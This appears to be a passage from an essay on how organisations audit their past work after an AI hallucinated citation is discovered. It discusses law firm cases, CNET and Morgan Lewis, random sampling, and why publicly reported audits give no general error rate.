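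The rest of the audit had a benefit that the break-even formula doesn't count. The judge cited the outside investigation when she decided not to suspend the three lawyers she had reprimanded. A sample might not have persuaded her, especially if the firm had drawn it. When an organisation has to convince a court, a regulator or a client, a complete and independent check can be worth paying for even if it finds no defects.

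In a few hours, the Mississippi firm could have checked a random sample of the associate's cases for other bad citations. Law360 lists 65 cases for the associate. If ten of them contained bad citations, checking ten at random would have exposed at least one about five times in six. This figure is rough because the list may not match the cases the firm had to search, and some of the faulty briefs didn't yet exist in March. Still, a sample that spring would have tested whether the first error was a habit, which a training course could not do.

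### Why these cases give no general rate

We can't tell from these cases how often a first AI error leads to more, because reviews that find many errors may be more likely to become public. Suppose 100 organisations review their work after an error, and 20 of them find many more. If three-quarters of those 20 reviews become public, but only a tenth of the other 80 do, the public record will contain 15 reviews that found many more errors and eight that didn't. A reader would conclude that about 65% of reviews find widespread errors, when the true figure is 20%.

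Law firms may be biased in the other direction. A firm facing punishment has a strong reason to tell the judge about a clean audit, and less reason to look where it might find more errors. Butler Snow asked for a modest sanction partly because the problem was "isolated". It had good evidence for this, but firms can make the same claim with much less. The head of the partner's group had earlier said that in more than ten years he had never known the partner to add a citation without checking it, but he described no system that would have told him if the partner had.

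Opposing lawyers find many of the errors, but they can't find all of them, and they aren't much of a check if they use AI carelessly themselves. In *Billups*, the school district's lawyers had not reported the false citations, and the judge told them that she expected better in future. O'Neal's *Judge Cancels Trial After Both Sides Submitted Filings With AI Hallucinations* describes another Mississippi case, in which each side's lawyers had separately filed invented citations. The judge disqualified all four lawyers involved. One of them had made more faulty AI filings in a Louisiana court, even after the Mississippi errors came to light.

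Many first errors may never lead to a wider review. In one run of 21 court cases, mostly from late 2025, the *AI Sanction Cases Archive* mentions an audit of other work only for *Billups*. Nine of the 21 involved people representing themselves, who probably had few other filings to check. In the rest, a firm may have done a review that the archive's short summary leaves out. A consultancy or software company that rereads its old work may have no judge to report to, so its results can easily stay private.

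The published results can't simply be added together because the audits counted different things. CNET counted articles with any correction, Morgan Lewis counted false citations, and the Mississippi firm counted court cases. Combining CNET's 41 in 77 with Morgan Lewis's zero in 2,400 gives a rate of 1.7%, but almost all of the denominator comes from Morgan Lewis, which counted the smallest units. An organisation that has just found an error would get better guidance from ten random checks of its own suspect work.
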